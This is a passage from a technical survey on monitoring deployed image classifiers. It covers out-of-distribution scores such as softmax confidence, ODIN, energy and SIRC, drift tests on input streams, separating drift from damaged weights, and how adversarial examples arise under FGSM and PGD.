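The theorem describes a limit, so it does not specify a distance at which confidence becomes high, and it does not cover inputs close to the training data. Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A one-line range check would also reject most of the extreme inputs. The frog is harder to deal with because its pixel values are ordinary.

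They therefore also tested images. They scaled up random noise until each of four classifiers reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Then they forced the pixel values back into the valid range. Every classifier still gave more than 98% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. The theorem doesn't guarantee high confidence on valid images, but the method it suggests works on them too.

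The effect was milder with real photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, whose classes it had never seen. Its confidence fell on the unfamiliar photographs but was still far too high, since it could not classify any of them correctly.

Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained another version of the model to give low confidence on noise images, including ones altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26% but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, so training on noise did not help with photographs similar to the training set. Scaling up the input could still raise this version's confidence to 99.9%, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

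### Maximum softmax probability and ODIN

As the noise example in the first section showed, confidence can separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones even when it is high for both. Researchers call the score that Hendrycks and Gimpel used there the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = max_k p_k(x)

The detector flags an input if S(x) is below a threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of scenes as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.95, even though average confidence on the scenes was 72%. The score did much worse when the two sources were similar. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on weblogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

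Liang and colleagues tried to widen the gap between the scores with a method called ODIN, which changes the calculation in two ways. It divides the logits z by a large temperature T before the softmax, and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence in the predicted class ŷ:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_ŷ(x; T))

Here ∇_x is the gradient, which measures how the log-probability changes with each pixel, and ε is the size of the shift. The detector runs the network again on x̃ and uses the largest probability, still at temperature T, as its score. The shift raises the confidence in whatever class the network has predicted, and ODIN relies on this increase tending to be larger for familiar images. Attackers use almost the same calculation to lower the confidence in the correct class.

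The high temperature helps because ordinary softmax runs out of room near one. Once the gap between two logits is 10, doubling it barely changes the confidence. When T is large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, so with K classes the largest probability is approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z_mean) / T)

The score then ranks inputs by how far the largest logit stands above the average logit, and large gaps remain distinguishable.

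Researchers often report results as FPR95, the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. The name can mislead because Liang and colleagues count *familiar* images as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts, and therefore misses. At this threshold the detector wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, which would mean 5,400 false alarms an hour for the camera with 30 inferences a second.

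ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 0.953 to 0.991 for a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with patches cut from Tiny ImageNet images as the unfamiliar data. FPR95 fell proportionally less in other cases, from 38.9% to 23.4% for a different network on the same images, and from 82.2% to 44.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with shrunken images instead of patches.

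These results rely on some knowledge of the unfamiliar images, but an operator usually doesn't know in advance which ones will turn up. For each data set, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose T and ε, then tested on the rest. They report that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects to the separate search for each data set and changes the method so that it needs only familiar data.

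### The energy score

Softmax discards one piece of information completely. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities keep only the gaps between logits and lose their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

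E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

They call this the energy, a term from physics. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the detector flags inputs whose energy is above a threshold.

For example, suppose that two photographs produce these logits in a network with three classes:

| Photograph | Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 5, 4 | 0.9966 | −11.003 |
| B | 7, 1, 0 | 0.9966 | −7.003 |

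Each of B's logits is 4 lower than A's, so the gaps between logits are the same for both photographs, and so is the confidence. A confidence threshold must therefore accept both or reject both. ODIN's temperature can't separate them either, because the gaps still match after every logit is divided by T. Only ODIN's shift of the pixels could separate them. An energy threshold of −9 accepts A and flags B.

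In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number received almost the same confidence (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

The two scores are related by a simple identity, where z_max is the largest logit:

log S(x) = E(x) + z_max

Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher z_max than unfamiliar ones, and these two effects partly cancel in the confidence score. Confidence can therefore be similar for both kinds of image even when their energies differ.

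It is less clear why familiar images should have low energy. Training minimizes −log p for the correct class, and adding a constant to all the logits shifts the energy without changing that penalty, so training doesn't directly control the overall energy level. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training images by raising the logit of the correct class, and they describe energy as theoretically aligned with how common an input is. Still, low energy on familiar images is a tendency that a developer has to check for each network.

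Energy can also fail on the inputs in the theorem. If the steepest slope on the ray is positive, the largest logit grows with α and the energy falls without limit, so the detector scores the input as extremely familiar. The damaged weight in the previous section has a similar effect, since logits around 10^37 give an energy around −10^37. Flagging unusually low energies as well as high ones would catch both cases.

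Liu and colleagues compared the scores on one type of network, averaging over six sets of unfamiliar images:

| Score | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.909 | 51.0% | 0.755 | 80.4% |
| ODIN | 0.911 | 35.7% | 0.774 | 74.6% |
| Energy | 0.919 | 33.0% | 0.796 | 73.6% |

Energy did best in every column, but with 100 classes it still missed nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar images. A method that measures distance in feature space, which a later section explains, missed 54.0% of them. The comparison also depends on the measure used. On CIFAR-10 with pictures of textures as the unfamiliar data, energy improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 0.885 to 0.852.

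The rarer unfamiliar inputs are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, as with faults in the first section. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, only about 1.3% of the CIFAR-10 energy detector's alarms would be correct.

Liu and colleagues got much better results by training the network further to give high energy to a large collection of unlabelled web images. FPR95 fell to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% on CIFAR-100. However, this loses the advantage of using the network unchanged, and it works only to the extent that the web images resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives.

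### Current results on OpenOOD

The early papers chose their own networks and test images, which made their results hard to compare. The OpenOOD benchmark standardizes both. Its second version, described in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), includes results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. The benchmark divides unfamiliar images into near and far sets. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the sets differ in semantic distance from the familiar classes. For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, while handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places are far.

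OpenOOD's code counts unfamiliar images as positives, the reverse of the convention above. Its FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Its FPR95 figures therefore can't be compared directly with those of Liu and colleagues, although AUROC means the same under both conventions.

*AOE* (2026) gives these averages for the maximum softmax probability:

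| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 58.7% |

An operator of the CIFAR-10 network would have to accept false alarms on almost half of all ordinary images to catch 95% of the near images. In the CIFAR-100 rows, far images are not always easier to detect than near ones. A texture image may look obviously out of place to a person but still produce large gaps between a network's logits.

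Newer detectors use models trained on both pictures and text. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses one of these, CLIP, to compare each picture with texts about the known classes and texts about things outside them. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it reached an AUROC of 0.967 and an FPR95 of 18.2% on textures, but 0.842 and 60.9% on NINCO, a near set. An FPR95 of 60.9% means that a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, whether familiar or unfamiliar, gets about three fifths of the other wrong. Near images therefore remain hard to detect, even with a much richer model.

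An average over several data sets can also hide large differences between them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing methods are strongly biased towards particular data sets or overfit to particular visual statistics. Such a detector may succeed by responding to how a collection of photographs was made rather than to the new classes in it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from the ImageNet validation set, which should make that shortcut harder to use.

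### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

A detector could score perfectly on these benchmarks and still miss wrong predictions, as the ape and the bear in the first section showed in principle. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turned this objection into a definition and measured how much it matters.

They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it classifies correctly:

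D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the true answer. An input outside this set is out of model scope, and an ideal monitor flags exactly those inputs. The definition depends on the particular network, so replacing the network changes which inputs the monitor should flag. The usual definition of an OOD input depends only on the training data.

The OOD boundary is also vague. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, and it is unclear at which step the images became OOD. A detector that flagged every image at the first step would discard about four correct predictions for each error it caught. The boundary of the scope is clear when the true answers are known, since each prediction is either right or wrong.

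To measure the gap between the two goals, Guérin and colleagues used their knowledge of where each image came from to simulate a *perfect* OOD detector. They combined three familiar data sets with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and tested two networks on each. The unfamiliar sets contained new classes, distorted images or adversarial inputs. With new classes, every flagged prediction was necessarily wrong, but in at least half of these experiments the detector missed more than 7% of the errors because the network had made them on familiar images. With distorted and adversarial images, the detector missed more errors, and many of the predictions it flagged were correct.

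The 7% depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are in the test, and it could be far larger in ordinary use. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes and that the network is wrong on 5% of the rest. It would then make 100 errors on the new classes and 495 on familiar images. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the first 100, or 17% of all the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also found that different detectors work best for the two goals. Of the six they compared, including maximum softmax probability and energy, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors. It draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. Its advantage did not appear in the OOD evaluation. The thresholds for the other five came from the test results, so those detectors would probably do somewhat worse in use.

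They suggest fitting a monitor only to the training images that the network gets right, which takes little extra work. Developers usually include the few images that the network gets wrong, so the monitor treats those errors as normal. Leaving those images out raised the average share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of alarms that were right stayed at about 0.68.

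The argument is convincing for a monitor that has to accept or reject one prediction at a time, but weaker for an operator who wants early warning. If fog is gathering while the answers are still correct, an OOD alarm is false by this definition, yet the operator would want to know about the fog before accuracy falls. The next section covers detectors that look for such changes over many inputs.

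The idea has since spread to aviation, where two papers on landing aircraft by camera use nearly the same term with different meanings. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats the scope as the inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of model scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output normally relies on.

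### Rejecting both kinds of error

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, adapt the useful part of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer. They divide inputs into correctly classified familiar ones, misclassified familiar ones and unfamiliar ones. An ordinary OOD detector tries to separate the unfamiliar inputs from all the familiar ones, but a selective classifier should separate the correct predictions from everything else. It doesn't need to distinguish a misclassified dog from an unfamiliar frog, since it should reject both.

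They measure success by the average cost of the predictions that the system accepts. A correct prediction costs nothing, a misclassified familiar input costs β, and an unfamiliar input costs 1 − β, where the operator chooses β between 0 and 1. If the system accepts W misclassified inputs, U unfamiliar inputs and A inputs in total, the average cost is

R = (βW + (1 − β)U) / A

Suppose detector 1 rejects 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 20% of misclassified ones, detector 2 rejects 60% of each, and both reject 10% of correct predictions. The network is wrong on 10% of familiar inputs, and β is 0.5. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, detector 2 has a lower average cost than detector 1 (0.047 versus 0.056), although it is worse at OOD detection. If 500 are unfamiliar, detector 1 has the lower cost (0.128 versus 0.176). An operator can choose β but rarely knows how many unfamiliar inputs to expect,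 so no ranking of detectors holds in every setting.

This framework also casts doubt on some of energy's apparent success. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it with photographs of plants from a different collection, iNaturalist. Energy had better OOD detection results than maximum softmax probability, but it was no better at separating unfamiliar images from *correct* predictions. Its advantage came from giving misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. This improves OOD detection results but lets more errors through. Xia and Bouganis expected this because softmax probabilities come from training the network to estimate which class is right, and scores that depart from these probabilities lose some of that information.

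Their method, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), therefore keeps the softmax score and adds a second one:

C = −(S_max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ is a softmax score such as the confidence, and S_max is its largest possible value. S₂ measures how typical the network's internal features are, for example by adding up their absolute values. The system rejects inputs with a low C. Xia and Bouganis set the parameter a to three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on familiar data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation, so tuning requires no unfamiliar images.

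For example, suppose that S₂ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, which makes a equal to 35 and b equal to 0.2. Three inputs could then score as follows:

| Input | S₁ | S₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, confident | 0.98 | 50 | −0.021 |
| Familiar, unsure | 0.60 | 50 | −0.420 |
| Unusual features, confident | 0.98 | 25 | −0.168 |

For the first two inputs, S₂ is normal and barely affects the result, so SIRC ranks them by confidence and can still reject the likely error. For the third, the low S₂ multiplies the small gap between its confidence and 1 by about eight. SIRC therefore gives it about the same score as a familiar image with a confidence of 0.84, and a threshold of −0.1 would reject it.

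Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC consistently matched or beat maximum softmax probability across several networks and sets of unfamiliar images, while existing OOD detectors did not. However, no choice of S₂ helped with every kind of unfamiliar image. Xia and Bouganis (2024) combine several secondary scores in a longer version, *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, and report better and more consistent results.

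SIRC addresses only part of the objection from Guérin and colleagues. It takes account of errors on familiar images, but Xia and Bouganis define unfamiliar inputs as those that belong to none of the network's classes. So a foggy photograph of a dog, which a network may classify correctly, falls outside their framework.

The formula also ignores the features when the confidence is exactly 1, because the first factor is then zero and C takes its highest possible value. The damaged network in the previous section gave exactly that confidence to every image that activated the faulty connection, so SIRC would accept all of those answers unless the monitor checked S₂ separately.

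## Gradual change in the inputs and tests on a stream

A camera whose lens collects dust over several months may never produce a single picture that looks unusual. The detectors in the previous section score one input at a time, so they could accept every picture while the network's accuracy slowly falls. A monitor has to compare many recent inputs with many from before deployment to find such a change.

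### Why many inputs show what one cannot

Suppose that a network's confidence on clean images has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and that drift (a gradual change in the inputs) lowers the mean to 0.87. The drop is only a fifth of the standard deviation, so a confidence of 0.87 on one image is entirely ordinary. Averaging reduces the random variation, though. If the images are independent, the average over n of them has a standard error of

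0.15 / √n

The standard error is 0.03 over 25 images, the same size as the drift. Over 400 images it falls to 0.0075, so the drift equals four standard errors.

If the monitor raises an alarm when the average falls three standard errors below 0.90, about one clean window in 700 triggers a false alarm. The same rule detects the drift in about 2% of windows of 25 images and 84% of windows of 400. A drift of size Δ equals k standard errors when the window contains (kσ/Δ)² images, where σ is the standard deviation, so a drift half as large requires four times as many images.

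### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be an input and y its correct answer. A population has a distribution of inputs, p(x), and a rule connecting inputs to answers, p(y|x). The kinds of shift differ in which of these changes. The examples use a network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patient records.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
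| Covariate | p(x) | p(y\|x) | The hospital starts to admit older patients |
| Label | p(y) | p(x\|y) | Sepsis becomes more common, but looks the same in each patient |
| Concept | p(y\|x) | Possibly p(x) | A new microbe makes the infection more severe in children |

A covariate shift changes the inputs by definition. A label shift normally changes them too, because more patients with sepsis means more records that look like sepsis. A monitor may therefore be able to detect either shift without access to the correct answers.

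A concept shift may be undetectable without correct answers. If p(x) is unchanged and the network is a fixed function, its activations, logits and confidences also keep the same distribution. A test that uses only these and the inputs therefore flags the same share of windows after the shift as before. Its detection rate equals its false-positive rate, and a larger window doesn't help. In practice the new microbe might also bring more children to the hospital, and a monitor could detect that covariate shift, but not the concept shift itself.

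A monitor that has the correct answers can distinguish concept shift from a change in the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two tests side by side. One uses only the inputs. The other uses inputs and answers, and adjusts for mild changes in the inputs before testing for a problem. If only the second test raises an alarm, the method diagnoses concept shift. If both do, the inputs have moved too far from the training data for the adjustment to work. In a simulation where patients became somewhat younger, the method adjusted and correctly raised no alarm, because the network had been trained on plenty of young patients. However, the method needs correct answers, which arrive late or never for many predictions.

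### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on raw images because each image has thousands of pixel values. So in *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of reducing each image to fewer numbers before testing, including running it through the classifier and keeping the softmax probabilities.

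The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test then compares one probability at a time. Let F(z) be the share of values at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new curves:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

For example, if 20% of clean images and 29% of recent ones have a value below 0.8, then Z is at least 0.09. A classifier with ten classes needs ten of these tests, which makes a false alarm more likely than with a single test. To compensate, Rabanser and colleagues divide the permitted error rate of 0.05 by ten, allowing each test a rate of 0.005.

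The experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with simulated changes such as noise, rotation and missing classes. Applying KS tests to the softmax probabilities worked best overall. This method detected the change in 19% of trials with 10 images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Faint noise went undetected in 90% of trials even with 10,000 images, as one would expect if it hardly affects the outputs.

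Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, simplify the test further by using only the confidence in the predicted class. For a window of m images and a permitted false-positive rate α, the alarm threshold is approximately

√(−0.5 × ln(α/2) / m)

provided that the clean reference set is much larger than the window. At α = 0.05 this gives 0.136 for 100 images and 0.043 for 1,000. A gap of 0.09 would trigger an alarm in the larger window but not in the smaller one.

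### The window method

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, start instead from selective prediction, another name for the selective classification in the previous section, with a threshold θ on the confidence. Their monitor tracks the coverage, which is the share of inputs that reach the threshold, without withholding any answers. A fall in coverage suggests that the inputs have changed. They measure confidence as one minus the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Entropy is low if one class has nearly all the probability and high if many classes share it.

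Before deployment, the developer picks a target coverage, say 50%, and uses a set of clean images to search for a threshold that meets it. The clean images are only a sample, so a threshold that passes exactly half of them might pass slightly less than half of all clean inputs. The method therefore uses the binomial distribution to calculate a lower bound on the true coverage. The search halves the range of possible thresholds at each step and calculates a new bound each time. Each step gets an equal share of a chosen error probability δ, which keeps the chance that any of the bounds fails below δ. With 49,000 images and δ = 0.01, the search takes 16 steps, and the threshold has to pass about 50.7% of the sample to guarantee 50% coverage.

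The developer repeats this for ten targets spread between 10% and 100%, and stores the ten bounds and thresholds. During use, the monitor measures the coverage ĉ of each new window at every threshold and averages the shortfalls:

V = (1/10) × Σ_j max(0, b_j − ĉ_j)

For example, with three thresholds whose bounds are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a window with coverages of 0.82, 0.36 and 0.11 has shortfalls of 0, 0.14 and 0.09, so V is about 0.077. A t-test then checks whether V differs from zero by more than chance would explain, and the monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is below α.

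Using several thresholds helps because a shift may show at only some of them. In a window of 1,000 photographs from outside the training distribution, the coverage bound still held at 0.9, and the largest shortfall was near 0.4.

The p-value may be unreliable. The bound guarantees coverage over all clean inputs, but a window of 50 images is a small sample, and its coverage at the 50% target varies by about 7 percentage points by chance. With a margin of 0.7 points, about half of all clean windows would fall below that target. The t-test also treats the ten values from each image as independent, although all ten depend on the same confidence. An operator would do better to calculate V on many clean windows and use those values to set the alarm threshold.

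This problem doesn't affect the AUROC, which needs no threshold. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and unfamiliar photographs, using 15 random splits of the data. The table gives the average AUROC for ResNet50, one of the three classifiers.

| Images in window | Coverage method | KS tests on softmax | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
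| 10 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Average confidence, the example at the start of this section, does worst. It can miss a change that raises the model's confidence on some images and lowers it on others. The coverage method clearly leads in small windows, but not for every shift. With ten unfamiliar photographs, a KS test on ResNet50's internal features reached 0.85, compared with 0.61 for the coverage method.

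The methods differ most in computing time. With a simulated reference set of a million images, the coverage method took 0.0005 seconds per window, while the KS tests took 95 seconds because they processed the whole reference set every time. Some of this gap is avoidable, since Sun and Lampert sort their reference values once, before deployment, and then only look up where each new confidence falls among them.

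More seriously, V counts only shortfalls. A shift that raises confidence pushes coverage above the bounds and adds nothing to V, however large the shift is. The damaged network in the section on corrupted weights gave one wrong class a confidence of exactly 1. Such answers pass every threshold, so V would be zero if they filled the window. A KS test measures gaps in both directions and would probably raise an alarm.

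### Harmful and harmless drift

These experiments reward a detector for flagging any change, even one that hardly matters. The faintest noise that Bar-Shalom and colleagues used lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The evidence for this shift is very strong (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the shift does not harm the classifier.

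*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when the model's expected loss rises too far above its level under normal conditions. By that standard, an ordinary shift detector can be wrong most of the time. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports four tabular data sets, including bank marketing and hospital readmissions, on which five standard detectors all separated old data from new with an AUROC of at least 0.9. On all four, the loss of accuracy was below the study's harm threshold of 4.84 percentage points, which came from a statistical bound for 1,280 examples. But some operators would call a loss of four points harmful.

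Labeling some of the new inputs is the most direct way to find out whether a shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then ask a person to label the images that it most confidently calls new. If the original network does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. They needed only one label for every hundred to thousand images, which is easy for photographs of digits but may not be for medical scans.

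Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to do without labels altogether. Their method, D3M, relies on the fact that training data usually leave some room for choice, so that many slightly different classifiers fit them about equally well. These classifiers should agree on inputs that the training data cover and disagree on inputs where the network is guessing. D3M works as follows:

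1. The developer trains the network with a final layer that produces a range of plausible logits for each input instead of a single set.
2. For a batch of clean inputs, the monitor draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range and measures how often each set disagrees with the network's normal predictions. It records the highest disagreement rate.
3. Repeating this on many clean batches shows how high the maximum normally goes.
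4. During use, the monitor raises an alarm if a new batch exceeds all but a small share α of the clean maxima.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records from general hospital wards, with a network that predicted death within 14 days. They trained the network on records from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. The network's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then tested with other age groups added, performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected it. D3M's advantage here was therefore that it raised fewer alarms when the drift was harmless. Both tests used past records, and D3M did not monitor a network in clinical use.

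Its results on small batches varied more. With 50 inputs and a permitted false-positive rate of 10%, it detected 99% of harmful shifts in tissue images from different hospitals and 74% in a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, compared with 12% for KS tests on softmax outputs on the latter. On heart disease records, its detection rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this variance as a shortcoming. Their theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and cannot cover a pure concept shift, which leaves the disagreement unchanged.

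Another approach borrows a detector built for adversarial inputs. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They train it to preserve the classifier's predictions instead of the picture's appearance. The score for an image x is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after rebuilding, p and q:

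S(x) = Σ_k p_k × ln(p_k / q_k)

If the probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15), the score is 0.01. If they change to (0.2, 0.8), it is 1.15. A high score means that the prediction changed substantially when the image was rebuilt, which is as relevant to a blurred image as to an attacked one.

The test used CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and other distortions at five strengths. Images whose predictions had changed from right to wrong had average scores 2.9 to 5.9 times higher than images whose predictions had not changed. This is encouraging because the score follows the damage to the prediction more closely than the size of the distortion. But these group averages don't show what share of errors an alarm threshold would catch. The scores of the wrong predictions also declined slightly as the distortions grew stronger.

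### Delay, mixed streams and repeated tests

A window has to fill before it can be tested. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second fills a window of 400 in 13 seconds, but a clinic that scans 20 patients a day needs 20 days. The camera's advantage is smaller than these times suggest, because neighbouring frames are not independent. Taking one frame a minute would reduce the dependence, but the window would then take nearly seven hours to fill. Rabanser and colleagues leave correlated streams as an open question.

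Drift is even harder to detect when it affects only some of the inputs. If it affects a tenth of them, the average moves a tenth as far, and the formula at the start of this section requires a hundred times as many images, so the example with 400 would need 40,000. In the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, 100 images were enough to detect the shift in 64% of trials when it affected all of them, but in 25% when it affected a tenth. They suggest using a detector for single inputs in such cases. To help the operator after an alarm, Sun and Lampert divide the confidence scale into bins that normally fill equally, then show a few images from the fullest one, where unfamiliar images are likely to be concentrated.

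Repeated testing also produces false alarms. With 400-frame windows and a false-positive rate of 5% per window, the camera would produce about 13 false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold reduces the number but lengthens the delay, and false alarms keep accumulating as long as each window gets a fresh test.

Prinster and colleagues avoid this with a betting scheme. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and gives each new input a p-value, roughly the share of reference inputs that are at least as strange. Without drift, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on low values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so a strange input with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the probability that the stake ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. A monitor that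 raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising one without drift, however long it runs. This version can work without labels if the measure of strangeness uses only the inputs. It assumes that the order of the inputs carries no information, which again rules out raw video.

### Drift or damaged weights

An alarm from any of these tests means that the measurements have changed, but a change in the inputs is only one possible reason. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that the same shift can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. They reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known answers to estimate how well the model now performs and how much a repair would help. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two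 sources generally improved both estimates.

A change in a network's outputs may also come from damaged weights. Sun and Lampert reason that if the distribution of inputs is unchanged, the distribution of outputs must be too, because the network is a deterministic function. This holds only if the function itself stays the same. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024) reports that the spread of a network's logits generally increases as faults in its weights increase, and *TERMon* (2026) found that harmful weight faults push internal features outside their normal ranges. A test on outputs or features can therefore raise an alarm because of a failing memory chip, even when the inputs haven't changed. *TERMon* also uses a much shorter window, with an alarm rule of two flags out of three, which a later section describes.

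Damaged weights would not affect a test on the raw inputs, but such tests are weak for images. The stored test images with recorded answers, described earlier, are a better way to tell drift from damage, since drift cannot affect them. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) reduces the set to a single artificial input, designed so that a sound network's logits follow a standard normal distribution. If the logits stop fitting that distribution, the network or its hardware has changed.

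## Adversarial inputs and the detectors built to find them

An attacker may need only one altered image, so a test that averages over hundreds of inputs will probably miss it. The change can also be too small for a person to see. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often let the attacker change each value by at most 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, that limit is 8/255, or about 0.03.

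### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear model, in which a logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. Adding a disturbance η changes it to

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel value then pushes the logit upwards, and the total increase is

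ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the mean absolute weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it has n = 3,072 values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 8/255 to each value, each contributes about 0.0003, and together they move the logit by about 0.96. If the wrong class trailed by 0.5, it now leads by 0.46. With the same change to each pixel, a larger image gives a larger increase.

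Random noise of the same size moves the logit far less. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input value goes up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.017. A network that withstands noise may therefore still fail against changes chosen to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two classifiers on noisy images of digits, and both misclassified more than 86% of adversarial digits.

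The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes this effect in terms of distance. A linear classifier that decides by the sign of w · x can be made to change its answer by moving the input slightly further than |w · x| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The new answer is wrong only if the true class has not changed. If the true rule is also linear, adversarial inputs exist whenever x is further from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary.

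A ReLU network is linear within each of the regions described earlier, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this makes it linear enough to be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as linear around one image and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the training loss. On CIFAR-10, this single step made a network misclassify 87.15% of the test images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong classes. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and recomputes the direction each time.

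In a linear model, the same pattern of changes raises a logit on every image because the weights are always the same, while in a deep network the best pattern varies by image. Unlike a linear model, a deep network can in principle keep its output constant around each training image and still separate the classes. Ordinary training doesn't require this, but adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, partly does. Adversarial training reduced one digit classifier's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

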